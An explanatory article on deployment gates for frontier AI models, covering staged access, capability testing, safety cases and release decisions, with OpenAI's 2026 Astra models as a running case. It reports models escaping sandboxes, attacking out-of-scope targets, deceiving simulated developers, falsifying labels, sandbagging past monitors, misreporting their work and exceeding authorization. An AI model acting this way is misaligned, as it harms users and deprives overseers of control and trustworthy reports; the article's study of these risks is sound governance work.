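# Deployment gates for frontier AI models: testing, staged access, delay and the holding back of successors

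## What is a deployment gate, and where in a model's life can one stand?

A deployment gate is a point in the life of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that it may not pass until it meets stated conditions and someone with authority approves. The most familiar gate comes before public release. Others come earlier, such as before a company lets its own staff use a new model or before it continues training one. Deployment gates mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

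Companies set their own gates, and governments can set them too. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) calls it "release gate regulation" when a regulator uses independent tests to decide whether a high-risk model may be deployed. Releasing a model in stages goes back at least to OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. Holding back training is newer. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one kind of training while it strengthened its protections, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

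### From pretraining to public release

The developer of an invented model, Tern, starts with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. A gate can stand before pretraining begins, although there is nothing to test yet. Belfield points out that people often learn what a system can do only after it has been trained or put into use, which is why governments have used the amount of computing as a rough proxy for danger. When he wrote, the common threshold for extra scrutiny was 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), about five times his figure for GPT-4. If Tern's developer planned a run above that threshold, it could submit a forecast of Tern's abilities, a plan for guarding against theft and a schedule of tests. Belfield suggests that regulators might in time have to approve such runs in advance, as they do rocket launches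 and certain high-risk biological experiments.

Pretraining takes months. During that time the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment, stored as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Testers can examine a checkpoint while training continues, so a gate can also stand partway through pretraining.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. Tern attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, and many of these tasks require it to work as an agent, running code and using tools over many steps. A model can do damage at this stage. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls that isolated them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could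 see the full extent of their abilities. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as training it to refuse requests, misuse filters, monitoring or security. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), explains that OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. A gate at public release would therefore never have applied to it. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for a gate inside RL itself, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run.

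After RL, Tern goes into internal deployment, where its developer uses it for real work, such as writing the company's own software. External deployment follows, giving access to people outside the developer, from a few partners to the whole public. The developer can widen access in stages, limiting who may use the model, for what, and how fast the group grows. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, recommended staged access for frontier models in its 2023 *Model Deployment Guidance*, at least until developers had demonstrated adequate safeguards. A gate can also come after public release. Under the expanded edition, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), a developer goes back through the process when an update significantly expands a model's abilities.

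### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, groups these steps into research, internal deployment and external deployment. In research, staff train and test a model inside a sandbox, a computing environment built to keep a model from reaching outside systems. In internal deployment, employees use it outside the sandbox for ordinary work. External deployment opens it to other people and organizations. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

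During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, 日本時事新聞 reports, because it does not yet trust alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions) to prevent harm by itself. Once the model leaves the sandbox, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. Before allowing this, the company tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow its behaviour. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing security limits, while others replay records of earlier work by Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Before external deployment, OpenAI runs further evaluations and automated attacks on the safeguards, publishes a report of the results and, for the most capable models, has outside parties run tests. Staff also review the alerts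 that monitoring raised during internal use, so some of the evidence for the external gate comes from the internal stage.

The public mostly hears about the last boundary. The one before it, between research and internal deployment, gives the model a path into OpenAI's own systems before the outside tests take place. OpenAI makes both decisions itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, may examine them, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The scheme has no boundary between pretraining and RL, which both fall within research. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese outlet IT之家, OpenAI says it is introducing safety documentation throughout training and expects this to slow releases.

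### The six parts of a gate

Any gate has a trigger, required evidence, a decision-maker, a default, a means of enforcement and terms for reopening.

The trigger is whatever activates the gate. It can be a change of stage, an amount of computing, an incident or a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook since 2025, has two such thresholds, High and Critical (OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026). A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whatever the plans for release. The threshold therefore also determines how early the gate applies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI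 judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Evidence usually means test results, which can mislead in at least two ways. Testers may put too little effort into elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do, and so mistake a capable model for a weak one. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently from how it would in real use.

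A list of scores also doesn't explain why those scores show that a system is safe. A safety case is meant to do so through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For Tern's internal deployment, the top claim might be that Tern will not seriously damage the company's systems while staff use it to write code. Two claims could support it. The first is that Tern cannot switch off its monitoring, with evidence from tests in which engineers let it try. The second is that the monitoring would catch a harmful act soon enough for staff to step in, with evidence from drills with staged bad behaviour. A critic who finds a flaw in the drills can then see exactly which part of the argument fails. Belfield notes that nuclear regulators already require safety cases. OpenAI calls them an aspiration for now, because each new level of AI capability brings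 behaviour that is hard to foresee.

The decision-maker is easy to confuse with the people who advise. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's committee oversees the decisions. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They normally supply evidence and have no power to decide. OpenAI named four organizations for this role in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026.

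A gate's default, meaning what happens if nobody decides, probably gets less attention than it deserves. Belfield describes a path from notification, where a company tells the government about a planned training run, to preapproval, where the run can't start until the regulator has assurance that the risks are low. Both systems could use the same officials and paperwork, but if the officials are short of time, the run goes ahead under notification and waits under preapproval.

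Enforcement can be technical, legal or economic. OpenAI has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Belfield proposes letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight. Reopening covers what would let a refused model through later and what would cancel an approval. Belfield says a regulator that still had doubts after testing could ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training.

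The table applies the six parts to the gate between Tern's internal deployment and its first outside users.

| Part | Tern's gate |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Tests show that Tern can break into well-protected systems without human help |
| Evidence | A safety case, plus a report from outside testers who had four weeks with the checkpoint meant for release |
| Decision-maker | The chief executive, on the advice of a safety panel; a board committee can overrule a yes |
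| Default | Tern stays inside the company |
| Enforcement | Engineers cannot copy Tern to customer-facing servers without two separate authorizations |
| Reopening | After a refusal: the outside testers repeat their attacks and new filters stop them. After an approval: any update that makes Tern better at hacking cancels it |

Suppose the developer changes only the default, so that Tern is released on 1 March unless the chief executive objects. The developer now has a release date that the chief executive can veto, and an unfinished test report no longer delays the release.

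The standard for passing also has to be set before the results are known. In established risk management, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an organization first sets its criteria for acceptable risk and only then compares its findings with them. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk leaves much to the decision-maker's judgement.

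### Four levers and the risks they reach

A developer can gate a model in four ways. It can slow access for testers and early users by checking who they are, capping their use or adding them in small groups. It can contain the environment in which it trains and tests the model. It can delay release, so that nobody outside the developer gets ordinary use of the model. It can also hold back successor branches, which are lines of training or research that start from or use an existing model and lead to the next one.

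| Lever | Misuse by customers | Theft of weights | Unauthorized action by the model | Acceleration of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing channels | Yes | Hardly | In part: it acts for fewer users | Among outsiders only |
| Containing tests | No | In part: closed networks also obstruct thieves | Yes, in training and tests | No |
| Delaying release | Yes, while the delay lasts | No | Only in outside use | Among outsiders only |
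| Holding back successors | Future model only | Future model only | Future model only | Yes |

Delaying release is the measure that gets the most public attention, but it leaves many risks in place. While Tern waits, thieves can still try to steal its weights from the developer's servers, and staff may be using it every day to build the next model. OpenAI estimated in its November 2026 report *Research acceleration* that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the rate varied widely with the kind of work, but they suggest that a model can speed up AI research without any customer using it. At its extreme, this process becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

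A gate aimed at this risk has to restrict what the developer itself does. One proposal is a fixed waiting period after training, during which the developer may not use the new model to improve future models. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems.

If a developer slows the channels for outside testers as well as customers, it gets its evidence later. Partnership on AI asks developers to give outside testers enough access, computing power and time before deployment.

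### Why open weights make release a one-time decision

Most of this assumes that the developer keeps the model on servers it controls and users send requests to it. Partnership on AI describes such hosted access as use without possession. If something goes wrong after release, the developer can restrict the model to fewer uses, suspend it for repairs, or retire it permanently.

With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can run or alter a copy. If a tester finds a dangerous ability in Tern the next morning, the developer can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies or stop their owners from removing the safeguards. The gate therefore loses two of its parts, enforcement and reopening. Companies that host or adapt open models can still refuse to serve a dangerous one, but they cannot reach copies on other people's machines.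 The developer has to gather all its evidence before publication. It could still offer hosted access first and publish the weights later, which would give it some experience of real use to inform the decision.

Hosted access is not fully reversible either. In adversarial distillation, someone trains a second model on the first one's outputs without permission, and the copy can gain dangerous skills without the safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. But customers can still see the model's ordinary answers, and attackers can train on those too.

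### Liability, monitoring and a general halt

Liability applies after harm has occurred. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The prospect of such a suit may make a company more careful beforehand, but it does not require anyone to examine a particular model and approve it before it moves to its next stage.

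Monitoring after release supplies information, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists among the sources for the company's risk assessments. An alert can trigger the closing of a gate, but without a rule for what happens after an alert, the model keeps running.

A gate holds back particular models or training runs until they meet set conditions, whereas a general halt would stop AI development across the field, whatever any single model's test results. The distinction can be less clear when a company stops a lot of work at once. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company used the time to investigate the cause and add blocks in two independent layers. This broad stop was closer to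 a gate than to a general halt because it had a specific trigger, covered only one company's strongest models, and ended after repairs.

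## How do tests decide whether a model may be released, and when do they mislead?

Before a company releases a frontier model, it needs to estimate how much harm the model could do and how much of that harm its safeguards would prevent. Testers supply both estimates, sometimes with large errors, and the company's leaders decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a useful example because it covers every step from the first automated test to the leaders' decision.

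### From a test score to a decision

The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose them because they could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each kind has its own High and Critical thresholds. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would. One sign of Critical is that OpenAI's models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months.

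Measuring any of this directly is hard, so testers give the model stand-in tasks, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. OpenAI chooses in advance a score on its automated tests that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. It runs these tests on every model the framework covers before deployment.

The result depends heavily on how well testers elicit the model's abilities. OpenAI's testers use the model's strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffold they have (software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps). If the company planned to publish the weights, the testers would also train the model further, because an attacker could do the same. OpenAI still treats the score as a lower bound on what users might later get out of the model.

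A safety margin is meant to allow for that gap. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would be dangerous if it could solve 80% of a set of hacking problems, and testers think better tools could add 15 percentage points after release. They should then raise the alarm at 65%. OpenAI's framework sets no fixed margin, but the company commits to starting work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

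The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside experts or a laboratory study. It weighs the scores together with other evidence, such as how well-designed the tests were, so a high score doesn't automatically put a model in the High category.

If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI assesses its safeguards. It separates harm by a malicious user from harm that a model causes on its own. For malicious users, it might argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it might argue that the model can't carry out the harm alone, reliably follows instructions, or can't reach anything it could damage. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard,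 set a minimum result, and put their findings in a second document, the Safeguards Report.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model on 3 September, describes a test by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Gray Swan used a set of 1,810 attacks that tried to redirect Astra with instructions hidden in the material it was working on. When attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario, they succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but someone still has to decide whether 8.5% is low enough for a product that reads strangers' web pages and emails.

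The advisory group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or narrower conditions of use. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. The same model could therefore pass with safeguards that would have been too weak a month earlier.

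The April 2025 version of the framework does not specify safeguards for models that reach Critical, its highest level. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such model at the time and expected to update the framework before it did. When Astra approached the threshold in the summer of 2026, OpenAI encrypted the model's checkpoints, extended monitoring to all of its tool use, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. The company paused work that did not yet comply. These measures are substantial, but OpenAI was defining which safeguards were sufficient for a Critical model while it was preparing to release one.

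### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind compare

OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 versions of that policy, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place before it deployed a model that had crossed a threshold. As a safety margin, it could also apply them before it was sure that a model had crossed one. It did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around published risk reports and safety roadmaps, and dropped its earlier promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate.

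Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its "critical capability levels", so that a model should trigger a warning before it reaches one. Under the September 2025 version, a model that has reached a level needs a safety case, which a governance body inside the company must find adequate before external launch. For the levels that concern AI research, the company extended this review to large-scale internal use.

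Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all tie the strength of their safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities, and each company decides for itself whether to release a model. Google DeepMind relies most on a single argument that reviewers accept or reject. OpenAI's rules allow it to change its standard in response to competitors, and Anthropic's rules no longer guarantee that development will stop if a standard is not met.

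### What outside testers see, and whether they can stop a release

Several organizations test frontier models before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its nearest American equivalent. METR is a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research tests models for deception and sabotage.

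These groups have mostly worked by agreement with the developers, although some laws now require tests. Under its framework, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and when such testing is "available and feasible". The advisory group considers their findings along with other evidence, but the evaluators have no vote or veto.

Tests can still change a product. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that carries out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day. Such a finding is easy to act on because the repair is quick and nobody wants the flaw. It is harder to act on a finding that the model itself behaves badly, because fixing it may take weeks of further training.

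Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. For two of them, according to OpenAI, it had high-volume access to a version that let it read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Apollo tested a nearly final version of the model in six environments. In one, a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs.

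AISI's results were more troubling. The institute built a simulation after models had attacked real open-source projects, whose public code many other programs depend on. It gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which Astra's earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every outside system, so Astra could do no real damage. In 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, Astra went after targets outside the exercise. In some runs it deceived the simulated developers who maintained the code.

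The wording of the task made a large difference. When AISI told Astra more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 runs in 500. Astra requested permission 81% of the time, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated. In separate tests, AISI did not find Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being told to.

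A later AISI report found that, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Astra was the safer model. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a serious attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

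Both results can be true. OpenAI's test had two planted targets inside the exercise, whereas AISI's opened up a whole simulated internet. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero in its test is limited evidence about other tasks. The disagreement is a good reason to have several testers design their tests separately, because anyone who saw only OpenAI's figure would have concluded that Astra had stopped crossing such boundaries.

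OpenAI published AISI's early findings in the document that announced the release. It restricted Astra's most advanced hacking features to selected users, but went ahead with the launch while AISI was still running follow-up experiments.

### What a pass is worth

Even a fairly good test will pass some dangerous models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that testers catch 70% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fail 5% of the safe ones.

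Of the 100 dangerous models, 70 fail and 30 pass. Of the 900 safe models, 45 fail and 855 pass. So 885 models pass, and 30 of them, about 3.4%, are dangerous. As a formula, with *p* for the share of models that are dangerous, *c* for the share of those that testers catch, and *f* for the share of safe models that they wrongly fail:

share of passing models that are dangerous = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

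The test cuts the risk from 10% to 3.4%, a useful reduction. But the result depends on two numbers that nobody knows for real models, as the other invented rows of this table show.

| Assumption | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Dangerous share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% dangerous, testers catch 70% | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| 10% dangerous, testers catch 90% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
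| 10% dangerous, testers catch 40% | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| 30% dangerous, testers catch 70% | 90 | 665 | 11.9% |

The last row matters because models are becoming more capable. If this makes a growing share of new models dangerous, passing a test of the same accuracy gives less assurance each year.

A second test helps only if it misses dangerous models for different reasons than the first. Suppose that another team tests the 885 models that passed, again catches 70% of the dangerous ones, and again wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. About 9 dangerous models and 812 safe ones remain, so the dangerous share falls from 3.4% to 1.1%. But suppose instead that the 30 dangerous models passed the first test because they recognise tests and behave well in them. If they recognise the second test too, all 30 pass again, and the dangerous share rises to 3.6% because the second team has wrongly removed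 some safe models.

Most known problems with testing lower the share of dangerous models that testers catch, and several would affect every test at once.

### Too little effort and too little time

Weak elicitation, from a clumsy scaffold or too few attempts, is probably the most common problem. OpenAI's rule about using the strongest settings and tools reduces this error but can't remove it, because testers have only the tools that exist on the day of the test.

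The test set-up affects measurements of behaviour as well as ability. OpenAI tested models in simulated offices, where they could do harm by sending a message or making a purchase without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol caused some unintended harm in 18.8% of tests. When the testers gave it a written policy on when to ask for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. The same change barely affected Astra's rate, which went from 3.4% to 3.0%. A score therefore applies to a model with particular instructions and tools, and a customer who changes the instructions may get different behaviour.

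Tests can mislead because people set them up incorrectly. On 22 September, nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests because the earlier runs had been misconfigured. Those tests did not measure whether Astra was dangerous, but tests that do can be misconfigured too.

Short test periods are a problem even when computing power is plentiful. Apollo had three days to test Astra, which was enough time for tens of thousands of automated runs but left little time to read the results, notice something odd, build a new test to investigate it, and repeat the process. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it had found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, partly because of the short window.

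Developers can keep testing after release and restrict a hosted model if they find a problem. This is reasonable for faults that cause small, visible harm, but it is a poor safeguard against severe harm and doesn't work once a company has published the weights. Giving evaluators earlier access would help more. Embedding them with the developer might achieve this, since they could start work months before there is a final version to test.

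### When a model recognises the test

Apollo's other reason for caution was evaluation awareness. In 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its chain of thought that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Developers can learn little from good behaviour in such runs about what the model will do for customers.

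The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to Codex in their ordinary work, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next step. Another AI model simulated the results of their actions. OpenAI's monitoring system then looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or disabling monitoring. It flagged only 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%).

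Astra still showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is OpenAI's best reply to the objection, and it makes evaluation awareness less likely to explain the whole improvement.

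However, the method only removes cases in which the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling what it writes. Testers asked models to follow odd rules in their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words while still solving the problem. Among chains of thought of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. But recognizing a test doesn't require complex reasoning, and a model could plausibly do it without writing anything.

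Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake, and sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly worked out that they weren't real, the results would be much less worrying. AISI could not yet say how much this had influenced Astra. It also pointed to real security incidents in which other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their limits. A model that attacks whenever it believes nothing is real is dangerous if it is sometimes mistaken.

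### When a model does badly on purpose

A model that deliberately underperforms in a test, which researchers call "sandbagging", could stay below a capability threshold and avoid the safeguards that come with it. OpenAI's researchers told Astra to underperform to see whether their monitors would detect it. Astra evaded even the monitors built to detect sandbagging. The newsletter Transformer reported that OpenAI acknowledged it would probably not catch the model sandbagging covertly. Transformer also quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked.

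The experiment showed that Astra can sandbag when told to, but not that it does so unprompted, so Williams's worry remains an informed suspicion. The ability alone still complicates a release decision, because a low score could mean either that Astra lacks the tested capability or that it is sandbagging, and the monitors can't reliably tell which.

OpenAI's framework gives testers two ways to handle sandbagging. They can find a method of elicitation that overcomes it, for example by training a copy of the model on similar tasks until it shows what it can do. Or they can use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. The second option is safer, but it puts strong safeguards on some models that do not need them. The cautious estimate made little difference to Astra's cybersecurity rating, which was already at the top of the scale. It matters more in biology and self-improvement, where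 a higher rating would bring new requirements.

Monitoring is a partial substitute for trustworthy scores, and works better when monitors can see a model's actions as well as its written reasoning. In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a copy of the company's systems while completing a normal coding task. A sensitive monitor with access to the whole record caught almost all of the successful attempts. The monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice did less well, and sometimes failed to rate the sabotage as urgent enough to page the security team. Sandbagging is harder to catch this way, because a deliberately wrong answer can look the same as an honest mistake.

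### Tasks that are too short and tools that arrive later

Some tests have become too easy to measure the strongest models. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon. The method needs tasks that the model usually fails. Once a model completes nearly every task in the set, testers know only that its horizon is longer than their longest useful tasks. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had reached 16 hours by May 2026.

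This ceiling is a problem for release decisions because the most worrying abilities involve long projects, such as running a cyberattack over many days or carrying out AI research without help. Testers can build longer tasks, but they must then pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one to find out how long it takes. They can also study how models perform in real work inside the company. That evidence is more realistic, but it is available only after the developer has started using the model, and outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of it.

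Even a perfect test only describes a model as it was when tested. Developers and customers later connect it to new tools, give it more time to work, or combine several copies. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. On 29 September, it added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to its safety report. The model was the same, but a system that works continuously has more chances to do harm than one that only responds to questions.

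OpenAI's framework partly covers this by requiring the company to reassess a model if a significant change in how people can use it makes the earlier reports no longer applicable. This rule is sensible for products that OpenAI builds itself, but it is less useful when outside programmers gradually improve their own scaffolds, because no single change is large enough to trigger a review. A safety margin has to cover those gains, and setting it means guessing how much future tools will add.

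### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

Tests can still stop a release despite these weaknesses. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to handle harder tasks with less human help, but in testing it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

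GPT-6.1 Astra also went beyond what users had authorized. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking for permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its limits and on telling users what work it had done.

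GPT-6.1 Astra was better in another way, because it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain spoke of a trade-off. One might exist because an assistant that learns to push past obstacles may also push past restrictions that someone set for a reason. OpenAI had not established that this was the cause, and said it would investigate while it continued to refine the underlying model. The case also gives a reason not to combine all test results into one score, since better persistence could have hidden worse honesty.

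The gate applied to only one model in its generation. OpenAI did sell a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and later kept its prices for the next version, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, fifty days after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It had already paused training before that cancellation, following the incident of 20 September. Bloomberg (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off its most capable models' internet access. That change makes training safer but doesn't by itself make a finished model more honest with its users. OpenAI's launch announcement focused on the quality of the new model's work and its lower price.

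*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes the main behavioural findings from the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. It was also easier to trick into answering forbidden requests, so OpenAI adjusted when it refuses. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and limited the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller group of approved users.

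The changes OpenAI described were mostly extra protections around the model. It highlighted comparisons with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, rather than with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These comparisons suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly back to GPT-6 Astra's standard for staying within its limits. The results on honesty are less reassuring, because leaving out known obstacles resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may well do this far less often than GPT-6.1 Astra did, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't show that.

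Outside groups tested the new model and disagreed about its abilities. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but the testing group Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, found some gains and some losses. On hacking, AISI placed the model at the frontier, while the security company Irregular saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that the model noticed it was being tested for biological ability and held back. That would explain the pattern, but so would differences in the tasks or in how hard each group tried to bring out the model's abilities.

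Those biology and hacking tests could not show whether OpenAI had repaired the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. To find out, an outside group would need to give both models the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and then new tests that OpenAI had not used while making the repair. New tests matter because a model is more likely to pass at least once if it is tested repeatedly. In the invented example above, a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing a single test. If its developer makes changes that do not fix the problem and tests it three times, the chance that it passes at least once is about 66%, assuming the results are independent.

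## How does staged access work, and what gets done while the public waits?

Staged access lets a developer learn from early use while others get time to prepare. OpenAI tried an early form of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by number of parameters, or weights. It published the smallest first because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. *Staged release*, a forum post about the practice, quotes OpenAI's timetable.

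| Date | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help people train detectors and study bias |
| August 2019 | 774 million | The first version of a report on the release |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

OpenAI and several universities studied the models between steps, and the November report gives their results. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of news stories that GPT-2 had written. The 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The last doubling in size barely changed how convincing readers found the text, which was a good reason to release the largest version. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, and it had found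 no strong evidence of misuse by then. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda.

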